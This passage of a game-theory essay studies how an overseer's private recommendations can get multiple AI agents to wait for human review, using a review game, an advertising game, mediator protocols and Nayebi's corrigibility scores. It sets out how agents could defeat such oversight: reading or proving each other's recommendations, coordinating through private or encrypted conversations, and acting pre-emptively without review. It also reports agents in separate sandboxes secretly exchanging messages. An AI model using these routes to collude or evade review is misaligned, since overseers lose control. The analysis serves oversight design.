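As in Aumann's 1974 game, an agent told to wait will act if it learns that the other was also told to wait. A public announcement would reveal this to both agents. Their actions after each announcement would have to form a Nash equilibrium, just as after a conversation, so the same 4/9 ceiling applies to an overseer who speaks publicly.

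Joint waiting ends if even one agent can see the other's recommendations. Suppose agent 1 can read agent 2's. Agent 1 then acts whenever agent 2 has been told to wait, which is three-quarters of the time, and waits otherwise. Its average payoff rises from 5.25 to 5.75, while agent 2's falls to 3.25. Agent 2 cannot protect itself even if it knows about the leak, because agent 1 will act whenever agent 2 is told to wait. Agent 2 then gets 2 by obeying and 0 by disobeying.

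An agent's own claims about what it heard are much less dangerous, because they can be false. Each agent wants the other to wait, whatever it plans to do itself, so it does best to say "I was told to act" even if it was told to wait. The claim is therefore not self-signaling in Farrell and Rabin's sense, so the other agent can reasonably ignore it and the overseer's rule can survive.

Unlike a claim, a log that the agents can read proves what an agent was told. Even a log that each agent may choose whether to show could undermine the rule. An agent told to act loses nothing by showing its log, and it gains if it has any doubt that the other will obey. But if agents told to act always show their logs, an agent that shows nothing must have been told to wait. In the half of cases where both are told to wait, each sees that the other has shown nothing and then wants to act. An overseer that relies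 on private recommendations should therefore make them impossible to prove as well as hard to read. This conflicts with the usual wish to keep open records of what agents have been told, though the overseer could keep a record that only humans can read, or release the record after both agents have chosen.

### Searching for the best rule

With two agents and two actions, the best rule can be worked out by hand. For larger games the overseer can use a linear program, which maximizes a weighted sum of unknowns subject to linear constraints. In the review game, the program is:

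- maximize w
- subject to 2a₁ ≥ w, 2a₂ ≥ w, a₁ ≥ 2b and a₂ ≥ 2b,
- with w, a₁, a₂ and b all at least zero and summing to 1.

Aumann proved that constraints like these exactly describe the correlated equilibria of any finite game, and that they enclose a polyhedron, a solid with flat faces. A linear objective always has an optimum at a corner of the polyhedron, and this one has five corners.

| Corner | Both wait | One acts | Both act | Payoffs |
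|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only agent 1 acts | 0 | 1 | 0 | 7, 2 |
| Only agent 2 acts | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2, 7 |
| Most joint waiting | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 5.25, 5.25 |
| Mixed equilibrium | 4/9 | 4/9 | 1/9 | 4.67, 4.67 |
| Most collisions | 0 | 4/5 | 1/5 | 3.6, 3.6 |

An overseer might want to minimize the expected harm from unreviewed actions rather than maximize joint waiting. Suppose agent 1 does more harm than agent 2 when it acts alone. The rule with the most joint waiting lets each agent act a quarter of the time. It is better to have agent 2 act every time and agent 1 never once agent 1's unreviewed actions are more than three times as harmful as agent 2's, even though the two agents then never wait together. A compromise that rarely lets agent 1 act would not help much, because agent 2 obeys "wait" only if it has reason to fear that agent 1 is acting.

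The program grows quickly with the number of agents. Ten agents with three options each have 59,049 possible joint recommendations but only 60 obedience constraints.

The alignment researcher Jessica Taylor has proposed another way to find a correlated equilibrium, by recasting the search as a zero-sum game between two AIs, in which one's gain is always the other's loss. She hoped that such a game would be easier to analyse and would leave the AIs less room to collude. It works as follows:

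1. An *actor* chooses an action for every player in the original game.
2. A *critic* picks one player, sees only the action chosen for that player, and proposes a replacement.
3. A fair coin decides what happens. On heads, the original actions go ahead and the actor receives that player's payoff. On tails, the replacement goes ahead and the actor receives *minus* that player's payoff.
4. The critic always receives the opposite of what the actor receives.

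The actor's average result is half the difference between what the player gets by obeying and what it gets by switching. If the actor always chose "both wait" in the review game, the critic would replace one "wait" with "act", and the actor would get 6 on heads and −7 on tails, an average of −1/2. If the actor uses a correlated equilibrium, no replacement can push its average below zero. In general, if the critic can hold the actor to an average of −ε/2, some player could gain at least ε by disobeying, so the actor's average loss measures how far the rule is from an equilibrium.

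The construction finds a correlated equilibrium, but not necessarily a good one for an overseer who wants deference. The actor scores zero with the best rule, but also by always having agent 1 act and agent 2 wait. One remedy is to add a small bonus to the actor's score, and subtract the same amount from the critic's, whenever the actor chooses "both wait". In the review game, any bonus below 1 leads the actor to the best rule. With a larger bonus, the actor would do better to choose "both wait" every time and accept the critic's penalty.

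Taylor noted two practical problems. First, measuring the value of the tails outcome requires carrying it out, so an agent would sometimes act when the actor had chosen for it to wait. She suggested usually following the actor's choice and running the test only occasionally, but was unsure when even that would be acceptable. Second, the two AIs might tamper with their reward signals, after which the game might no longer be zero-sum and both could gain by colluding.

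### When the overseer misjudges the payoffs

Both methods require the overseer to know what the agents want. Suppose the overseer believes the temptation is 1 when it is really 1.2, with the collision loss still at 2. The true ceiling on joint waiting is 2/4.4, or about 0.45, but the overseer uses the rule based on a temptation of 1. Under that rule, an agent told to wait thinks there is a 2/3 chance that the other will wait too. It therefore expects to gain 1.2 × 2/3 − 2 × 1/3, or about 0.13, by acting, so it disobeys.

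The outcome then depends on how each agent expects the other to respond. If both assume that the other will obey, both act every time and get nothing. But in one equilibrium, each agent ignores "wait" only one time in sixteen. Both then wait about 44% of the time and both act about 3% of the time, so the overseer loses little. We can tell from the obedience constraint that full obedience has broken down, but not which of these patterns will replace it.

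The overseer can build in a margin for error. Im, Topcu and Fridovich-Keil (2026), in *Chance-Constrained Correlated Equilibria for Robust Noncooperative Coordination*, study a coordinator that is unsure of the agents' costs and wants each obedience constraint to hold with a chosen level of confidence. They model the uncertainty as a normally distributed error that shifts all of an agent's gains from disobedience by the same amount. An agent's expected loss from disobeying must then be at least a certain number of standard deviations of that error, and the problem is still a linear program.

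For the review game, suppose the error has a standard deviation of 0.1. The ceiling on joint waiting falls as the overseer demands more confidence:

| Confidence that an agent will obey "wait" | Both wait |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.50 |
| 90% | 0.45 |
| 95% | 0.44 |
| 99% | 0.42 |

The original rule offers only 50% confidence because it leaves an agent told to wait indifferent between waiting and disobeying, so any underestimate of the temptation makes it disobey. At 95% confidence, the probability that both agents wait is already slightly below the 4/9 they could reach in the mixed equilibrium, although the overseer still prevents collisions. Im and colleagues also find that more confidence is not always better. In their numerical experiments, allowing for uncertainty reduced the realized cost of coordination by up to 35%, with the largest reductions at intermediate confidence levels.

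They also show which uncertainties are most worth reducing. Uncertainties are ranked by the product of how uncertain the coordinator is about the agent, how often the coordinator makes the recommendation, and the constraint's *shadow price*, which is how much the best result would improve if the constraint were loosened by one unit. In the review game, the shadow price is 1/4 for each "wait" constraint and zero for each "act" constraint. The overseer should therefore find out how tempted the agents are to ignore "wait", starting with the agent it understands less well.

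The overseer may also make mistakes when it sends its recommendations. In *Correlated Perfect Equilibrium*, Huang, Kline and Man (2025) study which correlated equilibria can survive small errors by the mediator. An equilibrium passes their test if the players would still obey under some pattern of arbitrarily rare errors that produces every possible joint recommendation. The best rule for the review game passes, because each agent would still be willing to follow its recommendations if the overseer occasionally drew them from the mixed equilibrium by mistake. But the test requires only one such pattern, and other errors could still cause disobedience. If the overseer sometimes told both agents to wait when it meant to let one act, an agent told to wait would think it slightly too likely that the other was also waiting, and would act instead. An overseer that cannot rule out such errors needs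 a margin here too.

Even a rule with accurate payoffs and a comfortable margin does not eliminate the other equilibria. The agents could ignore every recommendation, with agent 1 always acting and agent 2 always waiting, and neither would gain by changing alone. In *A difficulty in implementing correlated equilibrium distributions*, Kar, Ray and Serrano (2010) prove that, for a family of Chicken games, no mechanism can make a chosen correlated equilibrium distribution the unique outcome of Nash equilibrium play.

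If the overseer needs both agents to wait every time, it has to change the payoffs. Paying each agent slightly more than 1 for waiting when the other also waits would make waiting the better choice whatever the other does. In the cyber crisis, a promise to one agent was enough, and the overseer never had to pay. Here it would have to pay both agents every time, because an unpaid agent would still get 7 by acting while the other waits.

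## Whether agents can reproduce the overseer's recommendations by talking

In the review game, two agents who can only talk wait together at most 4/9 of the time, while an overseer's private recommendations raise this to 1/2. Talk falls short because both agents hear everything that either says. In a larger group, two agents can talk without the others listening, and game theorists have used such private conversations to replace a mediator such as the overseer. The agents must draw a joint recommendation with the right probabilities, using a procedure that no agent can bias and that shows each agent only its own part.

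### A draw that nobody can bias

A jointly controlled lottery prevents bias. Two random bits are enough for even odds. For other odds, Gerardi (2000), in *Unmediated Communication in Games with Complete and Incomplete Information*, has two players simultaneously announce numbers ω₁ and ω₂ between 0 and 1. The result is

ω = ω₁ + ω₂ if the sum is at most 1, and ω = ω₁ + ω₂ − 1 otherwise.

Suppose agents 1 and 2 agree that agent 1 will act if ω is at most 0.6 and agent 2 will act otherwise. If agent 2 picks its number uniformly at random, ω is also uniform whatever agent 1 announces, so agent 1 cannot improve its chance of acting. Likewise, agent 2 cannot improve its chance if agent 1 picks uniformly at random. But they have to announce their numbers at the same time. If agent 2 heard agent 1 say 0.7 first, it could say 0.1, which would make ω 0.8, and agent 2 would act.

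The lottery cannot reproduce the overseer's best rule, because both agents see the result.

### A hidden draw among four agents

Imre Bárány proved in *Fair Distribution Protocols or How the Players Replace Fortune* (1992) that four or more players can make the draw themselves and each learn only their own part. Suppose the review game also includes agents 3 and 4, which depend on the database but do not change it. Each may favour agent 1 or agent 2, so the group cannot trust agent 3 or agent 4 to make the draw alone.

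A deck of four cards can represent the overseer's best rule. Cards 1 and 2 mean that both agents wait, card 3 means that only agent 1 acts, and card 4 means that only agent 2 acts. Since only agents 1 and 2 need recommendations, a shortened form of Bárány's protocol is enough:

1. Agent 3 shuffles the deck and privately tells agent 4 the order, say 3, 1, 4, 2.
2. Agent 1 picks a position at random, say the second, and privately tells agent 2. The group has now drawn card 1, but nobody knows this. Agents 1 and 2 know the position but not the order, while agents 3 and 4 know the order but not the position.
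3. Agent 3 gives the cards random codenames, say C, A, D and B for cards 1 to 4, and tells agent 4.
4. Agents 3 and 4 each send agent 1 the order of the deck in codenames, which is D, C, B, A. They also each send it a list of what to do for each codename: wait for A, B and C, and act for D.
5. Agent 1 finds C in the second position and learns that it should wait.
6. Agents 3 and 4 do the same for agent 2, with new codenames.

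Agent 1 cannot tell A, B and C apart. Both agents wait on two of these cards, so agent 1 puts the chance that agent 2 is also waiting at 2/3, as it would under the overseer's rule. Neither agent 1 nor agent 3 can bias the draw alone, because agent 3 shuffles the deck and agent 1 picks the position. However, agent 1 must commit to a position before it receives the coded order. Otherwise it would choose the first position, where it is told to act.

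If all four agents need recommendations, the protocol becomes more complicated, because agents 3 and 4 already know the order and must not learn the position. Laclau, Vida and Azacis (2024), in *Unmediated communication in games with (in)complete information*, set out a version in which agent 3 would learn its action from these messages:

- Agents 1 and 2 send it the position, after renumbering the positions in a way that everyone but agent 3 knows.
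- Agents 1 and 4 send it the order of the deck, with the positions renumbered in the same way and the cards in codenames that only agents 2 and 4 know.
- Agents 2 and 4 send it a list of what to do for each codename.

Agent 1 can help with the second message because it has already received the coded order in two pieces, one from agents 2 and 4 and the other from agents 3 and 4. After the initial random choices, every message in the protocol comes from two senders.

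A deck of cards can only represent probabilities that are ratios of whole numbers. For some other distributions, Gerardi has the players first use a jointly controlled lottery to choose between several decks.

### When an agent lies

If agent 3 were honest, it could handle steps 3 to 6 without agent 4, and the agents could let it act as their mediator. A dishonest agent 3 working alone could send the two agents inconsistent orders, placing both of their "act" entries in the same position, and the agents would then collide a quarter of the time. If agent 4 sent the same messages as well, agent 1 would notice the discrepancy.

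In Bárány's protocol, a player who receives two different messages stops the conversation and reports the discrepancy. The players then check the record of past messages, identify who lied and punish that player with the lowest payoff the others can impose. They punish anyone who makes a false report in the same way.

As Gerardi explains, the players may not want to carry out these threats. Suppose agents 1 and 2 catch agent 3 lying, and the worst punishment available is for both of them to act, which corrupts the database. Each would get 0, but either could get 2 by waiting instead. A player who receives conflicting messages may also prefer not to report them. Neither problem rules out a Nash equilibrium, because nobody lies in equilibrium and so the threats never have to be carried out. Sequential equilibrium is stricter because it also requires players to choose their best response in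 situations that should never arise.

One remedy is to punish a liar by switching to a Nash equilibrium that is worse for them, which the others are willing to play. *Correlation Without Mediation* (Ben-Porath, 1998) shows that this lets players come arbitrarily close to any correlated equilibrium that gives each of them more than their worst Nash equilibrium, provided each has at least two different Nash payoffs. Agents 1 and 2 meet both conditions, since their Nash payoffs are 2, 14/3 and 7, and the overseer's rule gives them 5.25 each.

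Gerardi avoids the need for punishment by having three players send each message to a fourth, who believes the majority, so a lone liar is always outvoted. This takes at least five players, because in a group of four the senders and receiver would include everyone, and no message would be secret.

Laclau and colleagues need only four players. The players hold eleven versions of the conversation in parallel, including one for each player in which that player sends nothing. If a player's lies spoil the versions in which everyone speaks, the players identify the liar and use the version in which the liar was silent. The liar then expects the same payoff as an honest player, so players gain nothing by lying and nobody has to be punished.

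### How many agents it takes

With only three agents, the group may be unable to tell who is lying. If agent 1 complains that agents 2 and 3 sent it different messages, one of them may have lied, or agent 1 may be lying about what it received. Abraham, Dolev and Halpern (2007), in *Lower Bounds on Implementing Robust and Resilient Mediators*, prove that three agents can still replace a mediator if they know each other's payoffs and have a *punishment strategy*, a set of actions that leaves any lone deviator worse off than in the equilibrium, whatever the deviator does. Without a punishment strategy, three agents cannot reproduce some equilibria even approximately.

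Adding only agent 3 to the review game would let the agents match the overseer's best rule in a Nash equilibrium. Agents 1 and 2 plan to act whenever somebody cheats, so either of them would get at most 2 by cheating, and agent 3 would lose the database by cheating. However, this threat is not credible.

Abraham and colleagues also show that in some three-player games the conversation cannot have a fixed maximum length. If it did, one player might learn its result near the deadline while a second player still needed information from it. The first player could then mislead the second without fear of punishment. This rules out a three-player protocol that Ben-Porath published in 2003. His 2021 correction covers groups of four or more.

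When there are only two agents, both see every message, but encryption lets one of them hold a message it cannot read. Dodis, Halevi and Rabin (2000) used this to reproduce correlated equilibria between two players with limited computing power. One player shuffles and encrypts the list of joint recommendations, the other picks an entry without being able to read it, and each learns only its own recommendation. *Pre-play communication and coordination in two-player games* (Urbano Salvador and Vila, 1997) had claimed that two players could reach any correlated equilibrium payoff through conversation. Abraham and colleagues object that Urbano Salvador and Vila's later protocols, which use cryptography, have a fixed length and so cannot work in general, because the time a two-player protocol needs must depend on the payoffs.

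The table shows what players need to reproduce correlated equilibria by talking. Forges's 1990 result extends Bárány's scheme to players with private information.

| Players | Source | Kind of equilibrium | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Gerardi | Sequential | Without cryptography, only lotteries over Nash equilibria |
| 2 | Dodis, Halevi and Rabin | Nash, approximately | Cryptography |
| 3 or more | Abraham and colleagues, 2007 | Nash | Punishment strategy, known payoffs, no fixed time limit |
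| 4 or more | Bárány | Nash | Players can check past messages |
| 4 or more | Forges, 1990 | Nash | Players can check past messages |
| 4 or more | Ben-Porath, as corrected in 2021 | Sequential | A worse Nash equilibrium to use as punishment |
| 5 or more | Gerardi | Sequential | Three senders for each message |
| 4 | Laclau and colleagues | Perfect Bayesian, a standard similar to sequential | Eleven parallel conversations |

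These results assume that agents deviate one at a time. In the four-agent protocol, agent 3 could tell agent 1 the true order of the deck. Agent 1 would then know agent 2's recommendation and could act whenever agent 2 was told to wait. Abraham and colleagues therefore allow for coalitions of up to k agents, plus up to t agents with unknown aims. They require that no coalition can gain by deviating, and that the agents with unknown aims cannot make the others worse off. An overseer seldom knows exactly what its agents want, so it should not assume that t is zero.

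They give exact thresholds for conversations that take place in rounds, with every message arriving before the next round begins. AI agents on different machines may not share a clock. *Implementing Mediators with Asynchronous Cheap Talk* (Abraham, Dolev and colleagues, 2018) gives numbers that are sufficient when messages can take arbitrarily long. The last two columns show both sets of results for small cases.

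| Conditions | Number of agents n | One self-interested deviator (k = 1, t = 0) | Plus one with unknown aims (k = 1, t = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Rounds** | | | |
| No extra conditions | n > 3k + 3t | 4 | 7 |
| Punishment strategy, other payoffs known | n > 2k + 3t | 3 | 6 |
| Public broadcasts, small error | n > 2k + 2t | 3 | 5 |
| Cryptography, small error | n > k + 3t | 2 | 5 |
| Cryptography with trusted public keys, small error | n > k + t | 2 | 3 |
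| **Delayed messages** | | | |
| No extra conditions | n > 4k + 4t | 5 | 9 |
| Small error | n > 3k + 3t | 4 | 7 |
| Punishment strategy, other payoffs known | n > 3k + 4t | 4 | 8 |
| Punishment strategy, other payoffs known, small error | n > 2k + 3t | 3 | 6 |

*Communication games, sequential equilibrium, and mediators* (2023) extends the basic thresholds to sequential equilibrium when t is zero. More than 3k agents are enough if the agents talk in rounds, and more than 4k are enough if messages can be delayed. Neither threshold can be lowered in general.

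Reproducing the recommendations takes more agents when messages can be delayed, because agents can't tell whether another agent has gone silent or its message is late. If agent 2 waits by default when it never gets a recommendation, agent 1 can stall forever, act, and get 7. Abraham and colleagues deal with stalling by letting agents leave instructions for what to do if the conversation never ends. If agent 2's instructions are to act, agent 1 can get no more than 2 by stalling.

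### What the overseer can still add

The overseer's advantage over talk is most secure when there are two agents without cryptography, or three with neither cryptography nor a good way to punish each other. Even then it is not guaranteed, because in each case at least one game has an equilibrium that talk cannot reproduce, but the agents may be playing a different game in which talk works. The two-agent limit also seems easy for AI agents to overcome, since encryption software is widely available and they may be able to run it.

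Four or more agents with private channels can in principle reproduce the overseer's best rule, but they can equally well use a different deck. If that deck had one "both wait" card instead of two, they would wait together only a third of the time. Talking cannot make them wait together more often in equilibrium than the overseer's best rule does, because a mediator can reproduce any equilibrium they reach by talking.

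An overseer could try to keep its advantage by preventing the agents from communicating, but isolation can fail. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that METR and Redwood Research found that about 1,200 OpenAI agents in separate sandboxes had been exchanging messages.

The overseer can still help agents who can talk freely. The agents must first agree on a deck, on who shuffles it and on what to do about liars. They may disagree about the deck, since agent 1 would like more cards on which only it acts. A recommendation from the overseer gives them an obvious rule to settle on.

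An overseer also saves the agents from running a protocol, which would take several rounds of messages, secure channels and enough honest participants. The overseer only has to send each agent one private message. Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that their protocols replace trust in a mediator with trust in the communication channels, and sometimes in the system that issues public keys. They think people who want to collaborate may find it easier to trust these than to agree on an intermediary, and the same might be true of AI agents that distrust their overseer.

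Finally, the overseer may know something that the agents cannot learn from each other. Suppose the database is fragile one day in five, and on those days an agent that acts alone gets 3 instead of 7. Only the overseer can tell which days these are. Without this information, each agent expects 6.2 from acting alone, and the best rule has both waiting on 83% of days. The overseer can raise this to 90% by telling both to wait on every fragile day and letting one act only on some ordinary days. An agent told to wait then has an extra reason to obey, because the database might be fragile. But if the overseer announced which days were fragile, the agents would lose that reason on ordinary days, and the overseer could get both to wait on at most 60% of days.

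## An advertising game in which no recommendation works

An agent in the cyber crisis would wait if it trusted the other to wait, and an agent in the review game would wait if it feared that the other might act. A recommendation cannot get an agent to wait if it would rather act whatever the other does. Agrawal and colleagues give an example in which one agent has this preference.

A firm is deciding whether to run two advertising campaigns. Agent 1 controls campaign 1, agent 2 controls campaign 2, and one marketing manager oversees both agents. An agent can launch its campaign without asking (act), let the manager decide (wait) or scrap the campaign for good (off). If both campaigns run, the firm splits its budget 40/60 between them, so the joint utility is 0.4u₁ + 0.6u₂, where u₁ and u₂ are the utilities of each campaign if it ran alone. Either utility can be negative, because advertising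 costs money.

Each agent expects 0.48 from its own campaign and −0.48 from the other's, with a standard deviation of 1 in both cases. The manager knows the true values but sometimes errs, with β equal to 1. These assumptions give the following expected payoffs, with agent 1's first:

| | Agent 2 acts | Agent 2 waits | Agent 2 off |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1 acts** | −0.10, 0.10 | 0.41, 0.03 | 0.48, −0.48 |
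| **Agent 1 waits** | −0.18, 0.39 | 0.39, 0.40 | 0.49, 0.01 |
| **Agent 1 off** | −0.48, 0.48 | 0.01, 0.49 | 0, 0 |

Both agents care only about the firm's profit. Their payoffs differ because they disagree about which campaign will make money.

### Why each agent waits alone but acts in company

If the other agent is off, each agent gets 0.49 by waiting and 0.48 by acting. Both are therefore individually corrigible, but only narrowly, since each expects 0.48 from its own campaign and the threshold is 0.5.

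Suppose agent 2 acts. Campaign 2 will run regardless of what agent 1 does, so launching campaign 1 only moves 40% of the budget from campaign 2 to campaign 1. Agent 1's marginal contribution is 0.4(u₁ − u₂), which it expects to be 0.4 × 0.96 = 0.384. Its variance is 0.16 × 2 = 0.32, so the threshold for waiting is 0.16. Agent 1's expected contribution is well above this threshold, so it acts. Agent 2, whose campaign gets 60% of the budget, expects a contribution of 0.576 when agent 1 acts. Its threshold is 0.36, so it acts too.

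Both agents acting is an equilibrium unless one campaign gets nearly all the budget. An agent whose campaign gets a share s of the budget expects to contribute 0.96s, and its threshold is s², so it acts whenever s is below 0.96. Sharing the budget lowers the stakes, and the manager's decisions are least reliable when the stakes are low. If the joint utility had been the plain sum of u₁ and u₂, both agents would have kept waiting.

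Agrawal and colleagues explain the result as pre-emption. If an agent waits, the manager could run only the other campaign, which the agent expects to lose money. The agent launches its own campaign to prevent this. When both agents launch, they get −0.10 and 0.10, although each would expect about 0.4 if both waited.

### Ruling out every other recommendation

The only pure Nash equilibrium is for both agents to act, and a mediator cannot do better by randomizing, as it could in the review game. The following calculation shows this using the matrix of Agrawal and colleagues, though it goes beyond what they prove. One action *strictly dominates* another if it gives an agent a higher payoff whatever the other agent does.

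1. **Off goes first.** For both agents, acting strictly dominates shutting down. An agent told to shut down would always gain by acting, so no recommendation to shut down can satisfy the obedience constraint.
2. **Waiting goes next for agent 1.** Agent 1 prefers waiting only if agent 2 is off, which step 1 has excluded. Otherwise it gets −0.10 by acting and −0.18 by waiting if agent 2 acts, and 0.41 against 0.39 if agent 2 waits. An agent 1 told to wait would therefore disobey, whatever it believed agent 2 had heard.
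3. **Waiting then goes for agent 2.** Agent 2 now knows that agent 1 will act, so it gets 0.10 by acting and 0.03 by waiting.

The only correlated equilibrium is for both agents to act every time. Keeping the recommendations private makes no difference, because any recommendations the agents would follow tell both of them to act. Talk cannot help either, because there is only one Nash equilibrium it could lead to. The payoffs are rounded to two decimals, but the rounding is too small to reverse any of these comparisons.

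The result depends on the agents' beliefs staying fixed. Agrawal and colleagues assume that they do, and that each agent knows the other's beliefs, so neither learns anything from hearing that the other disagrees. Real agents might change their minds. If the gap between agent 1's expectations for the two campaigns fell from 0.96 to below 0.4, with its uncertainty unchanged, agent 1 would wait even if agent 2 acted. For agent 2, the gap would have to fall below 0.6. An overseer with good sales data might persuade the agents by sharing it, but a recommendation alone gives them no data.

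### What a small payment can buy

When all the agents wait, only agent 1 would gain by switching, and only by 0.02. An overseer able to pay agent 1 could offset that gain.

Monderer and Tennenholtz (2011), in *K-Implementation*, study an outside party that cannot change the rules of a game, forbid any action or fine anyone. It can only promise payments that depend on what the players do. The players must believe the promises, and the outside party must be able to see which actions they took. Monderer and Tennenholtz ask how much it would actually have to pay to get a chosen outcome z from players who merely avoid dominated actions. Their answer is

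k(z) = Σ maxₓ [uᵢ(x, z₋ᵢ) − uᵢ(z)]

where the sum runs over the players. In words: find the most that each player could gain by leaving the outcome alone, and add up these gains. The price of an outcome is zero exactly when it is already a Nash equilibrium. By this formula, joint waiting costs nothing in the cyber crisis and 2 in the review game. In the advertising game it costs about 0.02, or somewhere between 0.01 and 0.03 allowing for rounding.

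If the overseer pays agent 1 slightly more than 0.02 when both agents wait, joint waiting becomes an equilibrium. But both acting remains an equilibrium, because each agent still loses by waiting if the other acts: agent 1 loses 0.08 and agent 2 loses 0.07.

As in the cyber crisis, the outside party can remove the second equilibrium by promising payments it never has to make. In Monderer and Tennenholtz's own example, two agents choose between a fast and a slow service provider and do badly if they choose the same one. The outside party promises agent 1 a payment of 10 if both choose the fast provider, and agent 2 the same payment if both choose the slow one. Agent 1 then prefers the fast provider and agent 2 the slow one, whatever the other does, so neither payment comes due.

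The marketing manager could similarly promise agent 1 slightly more than 0.08 for waiting while agent 2 acts. Together with the payment for joint waiting, this makes waiting agent 1's best choice whatever agent 2 does. Agent 2 then prefers to wait as well, by 0.40 to 0.39. If the manager also promised agent 2 slightly more than 0.07 for waiting while agent 1 acts, agent 2 would not need to predict agent 1's choice. Since both agents wait, the manager still pays only about 0.02.

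The payment can be small because agent 1 is nearly indifferent, but agents with stronger opinions could require larger payments. Paying agent 1 also gives it an aim besides the firm's profit, which was previously all it cared about.

Changing the order of play could achieve the same result for free. If agent 1 chose first and agent 2 saw its choice, agent 2 would make the same choice. Agent 1 would therefore expect 0.39 from waiting and −0.10 from acting, so it would wait. This works only if agent 1 goes first. If agent 2 chose first and waited, agent 1 would act and leave it with 0.03, so agent 2 would act and get 0.10. In the cyber crisis, either order would have worked.

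### Mediators that play for the agents

Monderer and Tennenholtz introduced mediators that can also act, playing on behalf of any agent that asks them to. Researchers have since tried this design on language models. In the original definition, which *Mediated Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023) restates, each agent may send the mediator a message. The mediator announces in advance how it will choose actions for each possible group of senders, perhaps at random. Agents that send nothing choose for themselves. Monderer and Tennenholtz prove that the messages need no content, so each agent only has to decide whether to delegate.

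Delegation can work where recommendations fail because the mediator can respond to a refusal. In a prisoner's dilemma, it can promise to cooperate on behalf of both players if both delegate, and to defect on behalf of a player who delegates alone. Neither player can then exploit the other by refusing to delegate. *Strengthening Nash Equilibria* (2023) notes that Monderer and Tennenholtz had the more ambitious aim of finding outcomes that no *group* of players could gain by abandoning together.

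Suppose a mediator in the advertising game promises to wait for both agents if both delegate. Agent 1 then gets 0.39 by delegating. What it gets by refusing depends on what the mediator would do for agent 2:

| Mediator's threat | Agent 1's best response | Agent 1's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Agent 2 shuts down | Wait | 0.49 |
| Agent 2 waits | Act | 0.41 |
| Agent 2 acts | Act | −0.10 |

Only the last threat deters agent 1. To keep campaign 1 under review, the overseer must be prepared to launch campaign 2 without review, which is what it was trying to prevent. The overseer would not need to threaten agent 2, which gains nothing by refusing if agent 1 waits.

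The threat can be mild. If the mediator would act for agent 2 with probability p and wait otherwise, agent 1 gets 0.41 − 0.51p by refusing and acting, which is no more than 0.39 once p reaches about 4%. But a mild threat gives agent 2 less protection. If agent 1 refuses and acts, agent 2 gets about 0.03 if it delegated and 0.10 if it acted for itself. An agent 2 that doubts agent 1 will delegate may therefore refuse as well, and it is still an equilibrium for both agents to refuse and act.

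Punishment often harms the agents who carry it out. *Improving Social Welfare While Preserving Autonomy via a Pareto Mediator* (2021) illustrates this with agents booking tables at restaurants that have limited space. If one agent does not delegate, a punishing mediator sends all the others to the restaurant that agent chose, and many of them go without a meal. In the advertising game, agent 2 loses nothing by its own reckoning, because it prefers to act if agent 1 acts. The overseer is harmed instead, because a campaign goes unreviewed.

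Could a gentler mediator manage without the threat? Sandomirskiy and Wincelberg (2026), in *Delegation in Strategic Environments and Equilibrium Uniqueness*, provide a way to check. They compare two extremes:

- **No punishment.** If an agent refuses to delegate, the mediator carries on as before for the others, so it can sustain only coarse correlated equilibria.
- **Unlimited punishment.** The mediator can turn all the other agents against one that refuses. It can then sustain any outcome that gives each agent at least what that agent could guarantee itself against hostile opponents.

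They prove that a pure outcome a* is the only coarse correlated equilibrium if and only if there are positive weights γᵢ such that, for every other combination of actions a,

Σ γᵢ [uᵢ(a) − uᵢ(a*ᵢ, a₋ᵢ)] < 0

Each bracket compares what agent i gets under a with what it would get by switching alone to its action in a*. Let a* be the combination in which both agents act. If both wait, the brackets are −0.02 for agent 1 and +0.01 for agent 2. With weights of 5 and 1, the sum is −0.09, far enough below zero that rounding would not change its sign. The same weights give a negative sum for all the other combinations of actions. A mediator that cannot punish is therefore as powerless here as one that only makes recommendations.

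A mediator with unlimited punishment can sustain joint waiting, since agent 1 can guarantee itself only −0.10 and agent 2 only 0.10. Sandomirskiy and Wincelberg make the same point about the prisoner's dilemma, where defection is dominant but an intermediary that punishes defectors can still sustain cooperation. They are concerned with regulators who fear that platforms or cartels will help firms collude. Such regulators would welcome a game with only one possible outcome, but an overseer who dislikes that outcome has to change the game.

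### Building deference into the agent

Another approach is to change what the agents want before they ever meet. Aran Nayebi's *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* proposes an agent that maximizes a weighted sum of five scores:

1. **Deference:** +1 for waiting, −1 for acting without review or shutting itself down.
2. **Switch access:** a penalty for changing how likely the off switch is to work.
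3. **Truthfulness:** +1 if everything it tells the human is true, −1 otherwise.
4. **Low impact:** a penalty for changing what could still be achieved afterwards, measured on a range of other goals.
5. **Task reward:** ordinary usefulness, which must lie between −B and B.

The weights α₁ to α₅ decrease down the list, with gaps large enough that lower items cannot outweigh higher ones. One of the conditions is α₁ > α₃ + α₄/2 + Bα₅. Waiting instead of acting adds 2α₁ to the total and reduces the truthfulness, impact and task reward terms by at most 2α₃ + α₄ + 2Bα₅. These amounts are twice the two sides of the condition, so the gain exceeds the loss. Nayebi proves that under these conditions the best policy in a single round is to wait whenever waiting is possible, leave the switch alone, tell the truth and avoid lasting side effects, and only then to pursue the task. This holds even if the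 human is not perfectly rational or sees less than the agent does.

The theorem concerns one assistant, but its central idea also applies to several. A deference score with weight α has the same effect as adding 2α to an agent's payoff for waiting, whatever the others do. In the advertising game, neither agent ever gains more than 0.08 by acting instead of waiting, so any α above 0.04 makes waiting dominant for both. In the cyber crisis and the review game, the largest such gain is 1, so α must exceed 0.5.

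An agent built this way would wait even if the overseer recommended that it act, so the human would have to review everything. That may be acceptable for two advertising campaigns, but less so for agents that make thousands of decisions a day.

An agent that learns its scores from data will also get them slightly wrong. Nayebi bounds the probability of a failure (acting or shutting down unreviewed, lying, or causing a lasting side effect) by a constant times the total error. The bound is about 12% if the agent's total score is off by at most 0.01 and its planning falls short of the best possible by at most 0.01. This assumes weights of 7, 5, 4, 3 and 1, B equal to 1, and the most favourable value for the one remaining constant. The true failure rate could be much lower, but the theorem does not guarantee it.

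The guarantee for many rounds applies only to agents that care very little about the next round, and even less about the end of a long project. It uses a discount factor γ, the value of a reward in the next round relative to the same reward now. The theorem requires each of three safety margins to exceed 2γ/(1 − γ) times the sum of the weights, with the task weight multiplied by B. One of these margins is always smaller than α₄, but the sum is more than 4α₄ because the first three weights are all larger than the fourth. The condition can therefore hold only if 8γ/(1 − γ) is below 1, which means that γ must be below 1/9. Increasing the safety weights does not raise this limit, because it also increases the sum.

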